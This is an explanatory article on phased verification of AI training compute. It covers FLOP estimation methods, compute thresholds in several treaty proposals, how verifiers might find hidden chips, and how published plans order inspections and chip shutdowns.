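# Phased verification of AI training compute

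## What it means to verify a training run

Phased verification of AI training compute is a proposed way of checking whether companies and governments follow a rule about large AI training runs. Such a rule might forbid runs above a certain size, require a licence for them, or oblige developers to declare them. In each case, someone other than the developer must be able to check compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The party under the rule is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In most proposals, the prover is a state together with the companies on its territory, and the verifier is a rival state or an international inspectorate. A national regulator has an easier job, because domestic companies tend to be less willing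 to break the law, according to the *Summary* of verification work published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards powerful AI as an extinction risk.

The models in question are very long lists of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' requests. Both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic and run on specialised processors known as AI chips, GPUs or accelerators. Computing capacity is usually measured against the Nvidia H100 chip; an "H100-equivalent" is the quantity of other chips that gives the same performance as one H100. One chip is far too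 slow to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them with a fast network to form a cluster. A data centre is the building that houses the clusters, with their power supply and cooling.

"Compute" is a loose term. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, uses it to mean the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses. The model divides the use of compute into serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. All three draw on the same chips, which makes a verifier's job harder, because a hall full of H100s looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

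### How to estimate training compute

Training compute, in the strict sense, is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with it, measures speed: how many such operations a chip or cluster performs each second. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

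training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that the chips reach in practice. For language models it usually falls between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. The other estimate starts from the model:

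training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four. The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only those active parameters.

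Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster had a peak of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the run would take 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. At 20 per cent it would take 134 days, and at 60 per cent it would take 45.

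A verifier who knows the chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, can estimate total compute only to within a factor of three. The number format also matters, because chips typically do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. The model-based formula has small errors too. A fuller calculation for Llama, which accounts for the very long texts in part of its training, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 per cent more than the formula. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods agreed to within a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some of the inputs. That is accurate enough to distinguish a run at the limit from one ten times over it, but not to catch a prover who exceeded the limit by a third.

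The methods also differ in whose cooperation they need. Chip counts and running times can come partly from public information or from the company that rents out the chips. The developer holds the parameter and token counts and may well treat them as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators partly for this reason. That method also captures every operation that runs on the chips, whatever training technique the developer uses, but this means it cannot separate one technique's share from another's.

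### Why compute, and what it leaves out

Training takes code, data and compute. Code and data are easy to copy and hide, but compute is bulky. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. At that rate, Llama's cluster would have drawn roughly 16 megawatts for a couple of months, in a building with industrial cooling. The chips are also scarce, and very few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that compute can be measured and, unlike an algorithm, withheld. It also notes that the compute behind frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so the largest runs have so far become physically harder to conceal.

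Compute also has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before starting a run, so a verifier can in principle step in before the model exists. A verifier can't test a model's abilities until there is something to test, and MIRI describes the science of such tests as still in its early stages, with AI capabilities outpacing the testers. The UN board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliable about them to another party.

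In exchange, the verifier gets a measure of the run's size. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, and the relationship is reliable enough to forecast average performance across many tasks. It predicts performance on any single task poorly, as Erben and colleagues point out, so a government worried about one dangerous skill cannot tell from a FLOP count whether a model has it. The count also doesn't show what the developer wants the model for.

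The relationship between training compute and capability has also been weakening. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. Developers had usually put nearly all their training compute into the first stage, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on a later stage that improved its reasoning. Models can now also gain capability by working longer on each answer, which uses compute at inference and adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques, identified by two other researchers, for reaching frontier capability with a training run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute at inference. It also compares the existing rules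 that use training-compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference. *Small models, big threats* (2026) concludes that compute alone is an increasingly limited proxy for risk.

Monitoring compute can still be useful, but *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for it. Advanced models must still need large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the monitoring threshold must remain harmless. Either condition could stop holding as technology changes, even if no one tampers with an inspector's seal. The first fails if developers learn to spread a dangerous run over many small sites, and the second fails if algorithms improve enough that a dangerous model can be trained below the threshold.

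### The verifier's three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They divide the work accordingly:

- *Preventing escape.* Chips already under monitoring must not carry out a forbidden run.
- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.* New chips must go from the factory into monitored facilities.
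- *Detecting hidden capacity.* The verifier must find existing chips that nobody declared, and bring them under monitoring or have them dismantled.

A failure in one task undermines the others. If every new chip enters monitoring, the search for hidden chips can be concentrated at the start of the agreement and may then end. If new chips keep escaping monitoring, the search has to continue indefinitely. Even the most elaborate checks on declared clusters achieve nothing against a prover with a large enough undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Yet when they sorted the policies in eight published proposals, they found that the proposals gave more attention to chips already under monitoring than to either of the other tasks.

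They judge the other two tasks solvable, but this judgment covers only technical feasibility and only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics cards. They leave aside law, commerce and sovereignty, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part in practice.

The division also clears up an ambiguity in the phrase "undeclared training run". Such a run can take place on chips the verifier knows about, whose owner describes the work as something else, and the verifier then has to work out what the chips are being used for. It can also take place on chips the verifier doesn't know about, which means finding the building that houses them.

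An older scheme sorts the methods by the permission they require. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten. Five are national technical means in their broad sense, which a state can use with little or no consent from the other side. Three depend on access that the other side must grant. The remaining two depend on rules about how manufacturers build chips. Set against the three tasks, the ten fall out roughly like this:

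| Task | Little or no permission needed | Access needed | Rules on hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape | Whistleblowers; energy monitoring | Inspections of data centres and of AI developers | Chips that report forbidden uses |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Customs data; financial intelligence | Inspections of chip factories | Chips that report their location |
| Detecting hidden capacity | Satellite and thermal imaging; energy monitoring; whistleblowers | Short-notice inspections, once there is a suspect site | Little, since chips already sold lack the mechanisms |

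The methods in the bottom row, for finding hidden sites, are the most limited. Inspectors need to know where a site is, and tracking functions built into future chips won't cover chips already made. The search therefore relies mainly on remote methods, which a state can try to evade. Wasil and colleagues mention underground construction and disguised power use as ways to do so.

### Why do it in phases?

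A phased regime is a monitoring system that begins with limited checks and adds more in stages, each with stated conditions for starting. People propose it because the technology and government consent that a full regime would need will not all be available at once. Satellites can already photograph data centres without anyone's consent, but the images show only buildings, not what the chips inside are computing. Inspectors could learn much more, and MIRI thinks in-person chip counts could begin almost immediately with current technology. But inspectors need a government's permission to enter, and a government may fear that revealing the location or capacity of its data centres would give away other strategic secrets. Chips that can prove their own compliance without revealing their work might one day ease that fear.

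Those chips are not ready, and the UN board expects sophisticated on-chip solutions to take a few years to develop and spread to enough of the world's compute. It concludes that an incremental approach would have to begin with other techniques, such as self-reporting and tamper-resistant records. Experts disagree widely on whether chips could ever provide conclusive verification between hostile states. The board found some who think it is impossible and others who estimate that such chips could reach production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars.

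Phasing might also help politically, because a government that would refuse inspectors in the first year might admit them after a few years of declarations that checked out. Nobody has tested this for AI. The drawback of waiting is that the verifier knows least in the early phases, while chips and algorithms keep improving. As an example of late-stage verification, Gan summarises "Plan A", a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Even in this scenario, the two countries reach agreement in 2029 but don't pause until 2035.

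No international regime for verifying AI training compute exists as of late November 2026. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, not arms control, and says they include no means of verification or enforcement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a later understanding between the two presidents on human involvement in military decisions, which does not cover training compute. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with even that narrower promise.

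The closest thing in force is a regional law, the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes a compute threshold. The Commission can ask for documents and compare one estimate with another, but Erben and colleagues concede that this would not detect fraudulent reporting. They say that for direct verification, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

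## Choosing the rule and the compute threshold

Crossing the EU's compute threshold triggers a notification. Proposals for an international regime go further. The rule the parties choose determines what a verifier has to examine. The main candidates are a requirement to declare large runs in advance, a cap on the total FLOP of a run, a separate cap on further training of existing models, a cap on cluster size, and a limit on the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable.

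### What each rule asks a verifier to check

Advance declaration is the mildest of these, at least on paper. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates of the FLOP behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The standard would then tighten until each output carried a cryptographic proof of the compute behind it. In *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, he also proposes a government database where companies operating in the United States would register any run they expect to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

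*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at MIRI, would require far more. The developer would submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP, which staff of an international technical body would read under supervision. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the data centre, would have to approve the run in writing before it began. A verifier can use this submission to judge whether the planned run is allowed, but still has to find out whether the chips are running what was submitted and whether other chips are being used for an undeclared run.

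To enforce a cap on total training FLOP, the verifier has to calculate the total from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. It also has to be sure that it has found every part of the run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) warn that a cap on each chip or device fails if a developer splits one large run into several small ones. The evidence therefore has to show when one job starts from a model that another produced. Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower the total by changing the number format.

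Post-training is any training a model receives after its first long stage, for instance to make it follow instructions or reason better. A cap on post-training helps deal with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. A treaty can't recall those files, but it can forbid heavy modification. The draft therefore allows at most 10²³ FLOP of further training, and it treats all training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. Inspectors need to see a run's starting parameters as well as its FLOP count, because a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could be approved if it started from random numbers but would be illegal if it started from a downloaded model.

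Inspectors can check a cap on cluster size directly by counting the chips and examining the cables between them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, also tied a reporting requirement to clusters. According to the law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the order covered single data centres with 100-gigabit-per-second networking and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models applied only to training inside such a data centre, so a developer who spread a run over several smaller sites might not have had to report it.

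Spreading out a training run has also become easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable model performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between chips. They conclude that limits on connections are useful only alongside rules that track total compute.

The newest proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026), focuses on how a company divides its compute rather than on individual runs. It proposes shifting compute away from capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful. In its example, a limit reduces this research from 66 to 20 per cent of the company's compute, and serving customers takes 51 per cent under the limit. The company would log every workload in GPU-hours, with details such as the chip type, the user and the data, and might publish the split every two weeks.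 A verifier would need a complete account of the company's chips, including idle ones, because the reported shares are unreliable if part of the total is missing.

It would also need a definition of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety, and they admit they can't define it precisely. They think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. But even if the share were audited perfectly, a company that doubled its chips could double its capabilities research and still report 20 per cent.

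A share limit has the advantage of covering small experiments, which a cap on single runs doesn't restrict. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations in AI methods and calculates how many needed less compute than a given cap. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If past trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses more than negligible compute would need about 10²⁴ FLOP, and caps around that level might start to slow research. Scher and colleagues don't rely on this effect, and pair their caps with a ban on some kinds of AI research.

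### Where four proposals set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals for international agreements. One is *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which Aguirre describes as a plan to channel all frontier AI development through a single international entity. The figures below are in FLOP, except in the two rows on speed.

| Limit | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
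|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban: total training | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Ban: post-training | 10²³ | – | – | – |
| Ban: speed | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Licence or monitoring: total training | 10²² | – | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Licence or monitoring: post-training | – | – | Changes that increase capability | – |
| Licence or monitoring: speed | 16 H100s | – | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Some of these entries need qualifying. Al Ramiah and colleagues do want to stop training above a critical threshold, but they mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of the figures common in regulatory proposals, and they say crossing it would lead to higher scrutiny, which is weaker than a ban. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the compute behind any output of a model, including the compute used to produce the output itself, so it is broader than a cap on training. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s restricts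 how fast a system may compute its outputs, not the size of training clusters.

The compute limits in the strictest and loosest proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because their proponents want to stop AI development at different points. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be conservative because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, and about one thirty-eighth of what was used for Llama 3.1 405B. Companies would have to stop training runs of a size they already do routinely. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

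Aguirre's cap, by contrast, was higher than the training compute of any model that existed when he proposed it. Miotti has supported caps at both ends of the range. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommended a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT.

### The monitored tier

Scher and colleagues would allow training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval and monitoring. Developers in this band could use only techniques on an approved list. The international body could ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. Models trained at the bottom of the band have so far appeared harmless, but they would be monitored because a surprisingly capable one would show inspectors that algorithms were still improving despite the research ban, and that the thresholds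 might have to come down.

Inspectors can monitor these runs only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a location, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. This definition is meant to stop owners from avoiding the rule by putting a wall between two halves of a cluster.

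Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would cross the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could therefore train a model that should have been declared, but a banned run would be impractical.

Keeping banned runs out of reach requires a limit far below the cluster size that a verifier can count on finding. The same group estimates that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, but they also say that the international body might have to reduce it to eight.

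### How long a cluster takes to reach the threshold

The time to threshold is the time a cluster needs to carry out a given amount of training:

time to threshold = threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Suppose that each H100 has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that utilisation is 40 per cent. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Dividing 10²⁴ by that figure gives 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The same calculation for other clusters and thresholds gives:

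| Cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

On these assumptions, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The MIRI figures are based on speeds about two and a half times higher because they use 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. A cautious verifier would plan for the faster case, in which 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day.

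To catch a forbidden run before it finishes, a verifier has to check at intervals shorter than the time a site needs to reach the threshold, with enough margin to react. Quarterly reports, the starting point in Aguirre's scheme, would let a site with 10,000 H100s complete three runs of 10²⁵ FLOP between reports. Weekly visits to the same site would allow two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP between visits.

A lower compute threshold requires more intrusive checks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, even inspectors on call might arrive too late. The MIRI draft suggests that they should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, but 100,000 H100s could perform that much computation in seven hours. The verifier therefore needs people on site or instruments that run continuously. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, visits every few months would be enough for a site with 100,000 H100s, though not for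 a site with a million.

With records that the prover can't alter, the verifier could visit less often, because it could reconstruct what the chips had done since its last visit. But it might then discover a violation only after the model was finished, when the owner could already have copied the model file.

### Does the size of a run still indicate capability?

FLOP thresholds are useful only if larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and regulators can quantify it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of dangerous abilities miss any danger the testers didn't think of. Scher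 and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities if anyone could predict them confidently before training.

Heim and Koessler discuss which models to examine more closely, and a rough correlation is enough for that purpose. A ban requires a stronger assumption, that models below the limit are safe enough to leave alone. That assumption has become harder to defend as developers find ways to improve a model with little or no increase in the size of its main training run.

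In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a verifier might mistake it for ordinary use of the model, and the basic formula of six operations per parameter per token leaves it out.

The simplest approach is to count all training compute. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in their definition of a training run, and their draft caps the post-training of existing models. They cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1. If DeepSeek spent about a fifth of that on the later reasoning stage, the stage took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times that cap. Counting all training compute looks sound for the methods of 2025, provided that the verifier can tell a model's practice attempts from its answers to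 customers.

Distillation is harder to handle. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with much less compute. Under the accounting rule in Aguirre's appendixes, a distilled model's training compute includes the compute that went into the larger model. The rule also counts fine-tuning and the preparation of training data, but not discarded trial models.

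This answers the objection in principle, but the verifier now has to trace a model's ancestry. If the large model belonged to another company, or if nobody published its training compute, the verifier would have to guess part of the total. The MIRI draft would also let inspectors see the training data and refuse techniques that aren't on the approved list, but only for runs large enough to be monitored.

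Extra compute at inference is the most serious difficulty, because accounting for training compute doesn't capture it. Aguirre's limits on the compute used for each output and on the speed of computation are meant to address this. But his speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is high enough that a single AI system would need about 100,000 H100s running at full speed to reach it. A lower limit would require the verifier to monitor more of the chips that serve ordinary customers.

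Scher and colleagues accept that inference is a weak point of their proposed treaty. They see early signs, beginning with OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, that progress may come to depend less on very large training runs. They think the treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could deteriorate if governments waited. Once a model exists that can cause catastrophic harm when people run it, controls on training are no longer enough, and controls on inference would be more invasive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that regulating the uses of AI instead of the models can be just as onerous, and often much more so.

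A partial remedy is to keep the FLOP threshold and adjust it using capability tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revising the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The tests would measure general ability, so their designers would not need to anticipate every danger. The tests would still need a wide safety margin while the science of testing is immature, and they could reveal a more efficient way of training only after someone had used it.

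## Setting the order of the phases

No verifier can enforce a compute threshold everywhere on the first day, so the parties have to decide which checks come first. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements on AI by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint institution, or one to share chips or knowledge about AI risks if the state sharing them can tolerate some risk of misuse. Any limit on training requires rules about what data centres compute. States could not yet verify such rules, but Harack and colleagues think they could with five years of effort.

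They base this view on the pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. It also needs a data centre that both sides have checked, where the two sides can analyse sensitive records without exposing them.

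Any plan therefore has a gap between the day the parties agree on a rule and the day they can fully verify it. The published plans differ on what to do about the chips in the meantime.

### What the plans put first

A national regulator can start with paperwork, because it can order companies to report. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes tightening four duties that governments had begun to impose on AI companies, one in each phase. In phase 1, companies would go from giving notice of a large training run to submitting a risk assessment, like the safety case for a nuclear power plant, and perhaps later asking for approval. Phase 2 would move from security reports to stricter standards against theft and tampering. Phase 3 would add usage reports, audits and possibly inspections to the existing reports on large data centres. In phase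 4, independent testers would examine the finished model and regulators would decide whether the company may release it.

The phases are numbered, but the scheme does not make any phase conditional on another. Each duty becomes stricter "over time" as AI becomes more capable, and Belfield gives no dates. Audits come third, so until then a government learns mainly about the runs that companies choose to report. He proposes denying uncooperative companies large concentrations of advanced chips. At the international level, trial inspections are the last of five steps towards an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A parallel agreement on chips would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity. Belfield expects that building these institutions may take years or decades.

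*Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 and pause in 2035. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries start by taking joint control of new chips. The few companies that design and make them may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to check. Next, the countries look for existing chips, using sales records and the size of large data centres, and expect to find 98.5 per cent of them. They then move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect.

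The equipment for seeing what whitesites compute would take one or two years to prepare. That estimate comes from a supporter, the blog's author, who wrote some of the scenario and has recommended grants to organisations building the equipment. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the Oxford report's figure of five years, which is a benchmark for what serious effort could achieve, not a forecast of when the first devices will work.

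Once the chips are under control, Plan A lets training speed up again. In the early 2030s, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, then pause when models are about as capable as the most gifted humans. Researchers use those models to work on making more powerful models safe. The scenario delays superintelligence until 2040.

Finishing Plan A late would also be risky. Its forecasters calculate that a country using the hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small hidden site do what now takes a huge one. The agreement also might not last. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

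Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. If engineers waited for the agreement in 2029 before starting on the verification equipment, they would finish in 2030 or 2031, so preparation has to be a separate phase before the agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, covers this phase in a set of recommendations from August 2026. IFP wrote them after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI.

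IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, provide test hardware and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two federal research agencies would fund verification research, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without permission. None of this would restrict training. IFP also proposes that analysts set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff towards serving users or safety.

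In the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose a series of stages leading from the present to the full agreement, with a coalition that begins with the United States and China and then expands. The chip controls, however, are strict as soon as the agreement applies. The coalition locates existing chips, tracks new ones and puts every cluster above the 16-chip limit in a monitored facility, and inspectors have continuing physical access. As engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, owners can use their chips for more kinds of safe work, with fewer inspections.

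Article VII of the treaty text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires chips to be off whenever the international agency judges that current methods can't give enough assurance about how the chips are used. Inspectors, or another method the agency approves, must then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

| Plan and phase | What it adds | Access and technology | Time | What starts the next phase |
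|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, phase 1 | Risk assessment before a large run | Company documents, outside assessors | No dates | Rising capabilities and risks |
| Belfield, phase 2 | Stricter security | Help from security agencies | No dates | Rising capabilities and risks |
| Belfield, phase 3 | Usage reports and audits | Data-centre records, later inspections | No dates | Rising capabilities and risks |
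| Belfield, phase 4 | Approval before release | Independent access to the model | No dates | Last phase |
| Plan A, securing chips | Control of new chips, search for old ones | Factory auditors, sales records | From 2029 | Confidence that nearly all chips are under control |
| Plan A, whitesites | Mutual audits of computing | Foreign auditors, new monitoring equipment | 1–2 years for the equipment | Both countries can see how the chips are used |
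| Plan A, managed growth | Rising ceiling on capabilities | Whitesites | Early 2030s | Models match the most gifted humans |
| Plan A, pause | No stronger models | Whitesites | Mid-2030s to about 2040 | Confidence that stronger AI is safe |
| Scher and colleagues, first controls | Chips in monitored facilities, off if necessary | Inspectors with continuing access | No dates | Methods that give enough assurance |
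| Scher and colleagues, later controls | More permitted uses, fewer inspections | Tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms | Possibly decades | The world can develop superintelligence safely |
| Harack and colleagues, today | Sharing knowledge, chips or resources | Existing tools | Now | Investment in verification |
| Harack and colleagues, later | Rules on data-centre computing | New hardware, a jointly checked data centre | Within five years, with serious effort | Last phase |
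| IFP, preparation | Prototypes, test sites, risk thresholds | Mostly domestic | Now | Automated research crosses a threshold |
| IFP, pacing | Compute moves to other uses | Company cooperation, government incentives | No dates | Not specified |

The proposals disagree most in the last column. Belfield and IFP would move to the next phase as the danger grows, so if governments recognise the danger late, risky training continues in the meantime. Scher and colleagues would relax the controls as verification improves, which leaves chips idle if the tools arrive late.

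### Should chips keep running until the tools are ready?

The case for starting with light requirements and adding stricter ones later is that governments can begin now, with powers they already have, before either side would admit the other's inspectors. Few companies are large enough to be affected. Belfield expects each to carry out a frontier run only once or twice a year, so he thinks compliance would cost a small fraction of what development costs. Hospitals, software companies and everyone else who uses existing models would carry on as before. Officials would learn which reports are useful before they had to rely on them to check a rival's compliance, and Harack and colleagues list gradual implementation among the best practices in verification. If AI turned out to be less dangerous than feared, governments would have given up very little, which is one of IFP's criteria for acting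 now.

The drawback is that training continues while the verifier's ability to check it is most limited. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for a dozen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the verification tools take two years to be ready, the cluster could complete 25 such runs before anyone can check them properly, and if they take five, more than 60. The finished models would still exist even if a later rule stopped further runs.

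Building up also tends to stall, because each new phase needs its own political decision and the companies under the rules will argue that the current phase is working. A clean record under light checks proves little, since those checks would miss many violations. The process can also go backwards. Several of the American duties that Belfield used as the basis for his phases came from President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. A treaty could guard against stalling by having each phase start on a set date unless both sides vote to delay it, but none of these plans does so for the whole sequence.

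Shutting the chips down until the verification tools are ready avoids the gap. It is much easier to tell whether a chip is on than what it is computing. An inspector can check the power supply, and heat-detecting satellites might confirm that a large site has shut down. This approach doesn't require trusting new hardware, and a delay in developing the tools wouldn't allow a forbidden training run at a declared site. Chip owners would also have a strong motive to help build the tools, because they couldn't use their chips again until the tools were ready.

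This is the better order if a catastrophe could come from one more training run, as MIRI fears. But it is expensive. At the price Scher and colleagues give for a small cluster, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. While the chips sat unused, they would lose value and their users would lose services. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, cost industry and financial markets money, risk exposing secrets and give up the American lead.

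Inspectors would also have to be present all the time, since a large site could complete a forbidden run between daily visits. Switching off declared chips makes undeclared ones more useful, because a country with a hidden cluster no longer has to compete with its rival's declared clusters. Chips in countries outside the agreement become more useful for the same reason. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

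The most likely failure, though, is that the two governments never begin, because this order asks for the greatest sacrifice and the most intrusive access on the first day, when they trust each other least. If they did begin, owners with billions of dollars in idle chips would press the agency to accept a weak tool so that they could restart. The chips would also remain intact, so both countries could resume training within days if the agreement collapsed.

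Some arrangements fall between the two. Article VII lets the agency limit the speed of connections between chips, so that the chips can still serve customers but are poorly suited to training. That would spare much of the economy, but developers have learned to train with far slower connections, so the restriction may become less effective. Plan A goes further by moving chips to sites that both sides can audit and then allowing training under a shared ceiling. It would still need an arrangement for the year or two before the monitoring equipment is ready.

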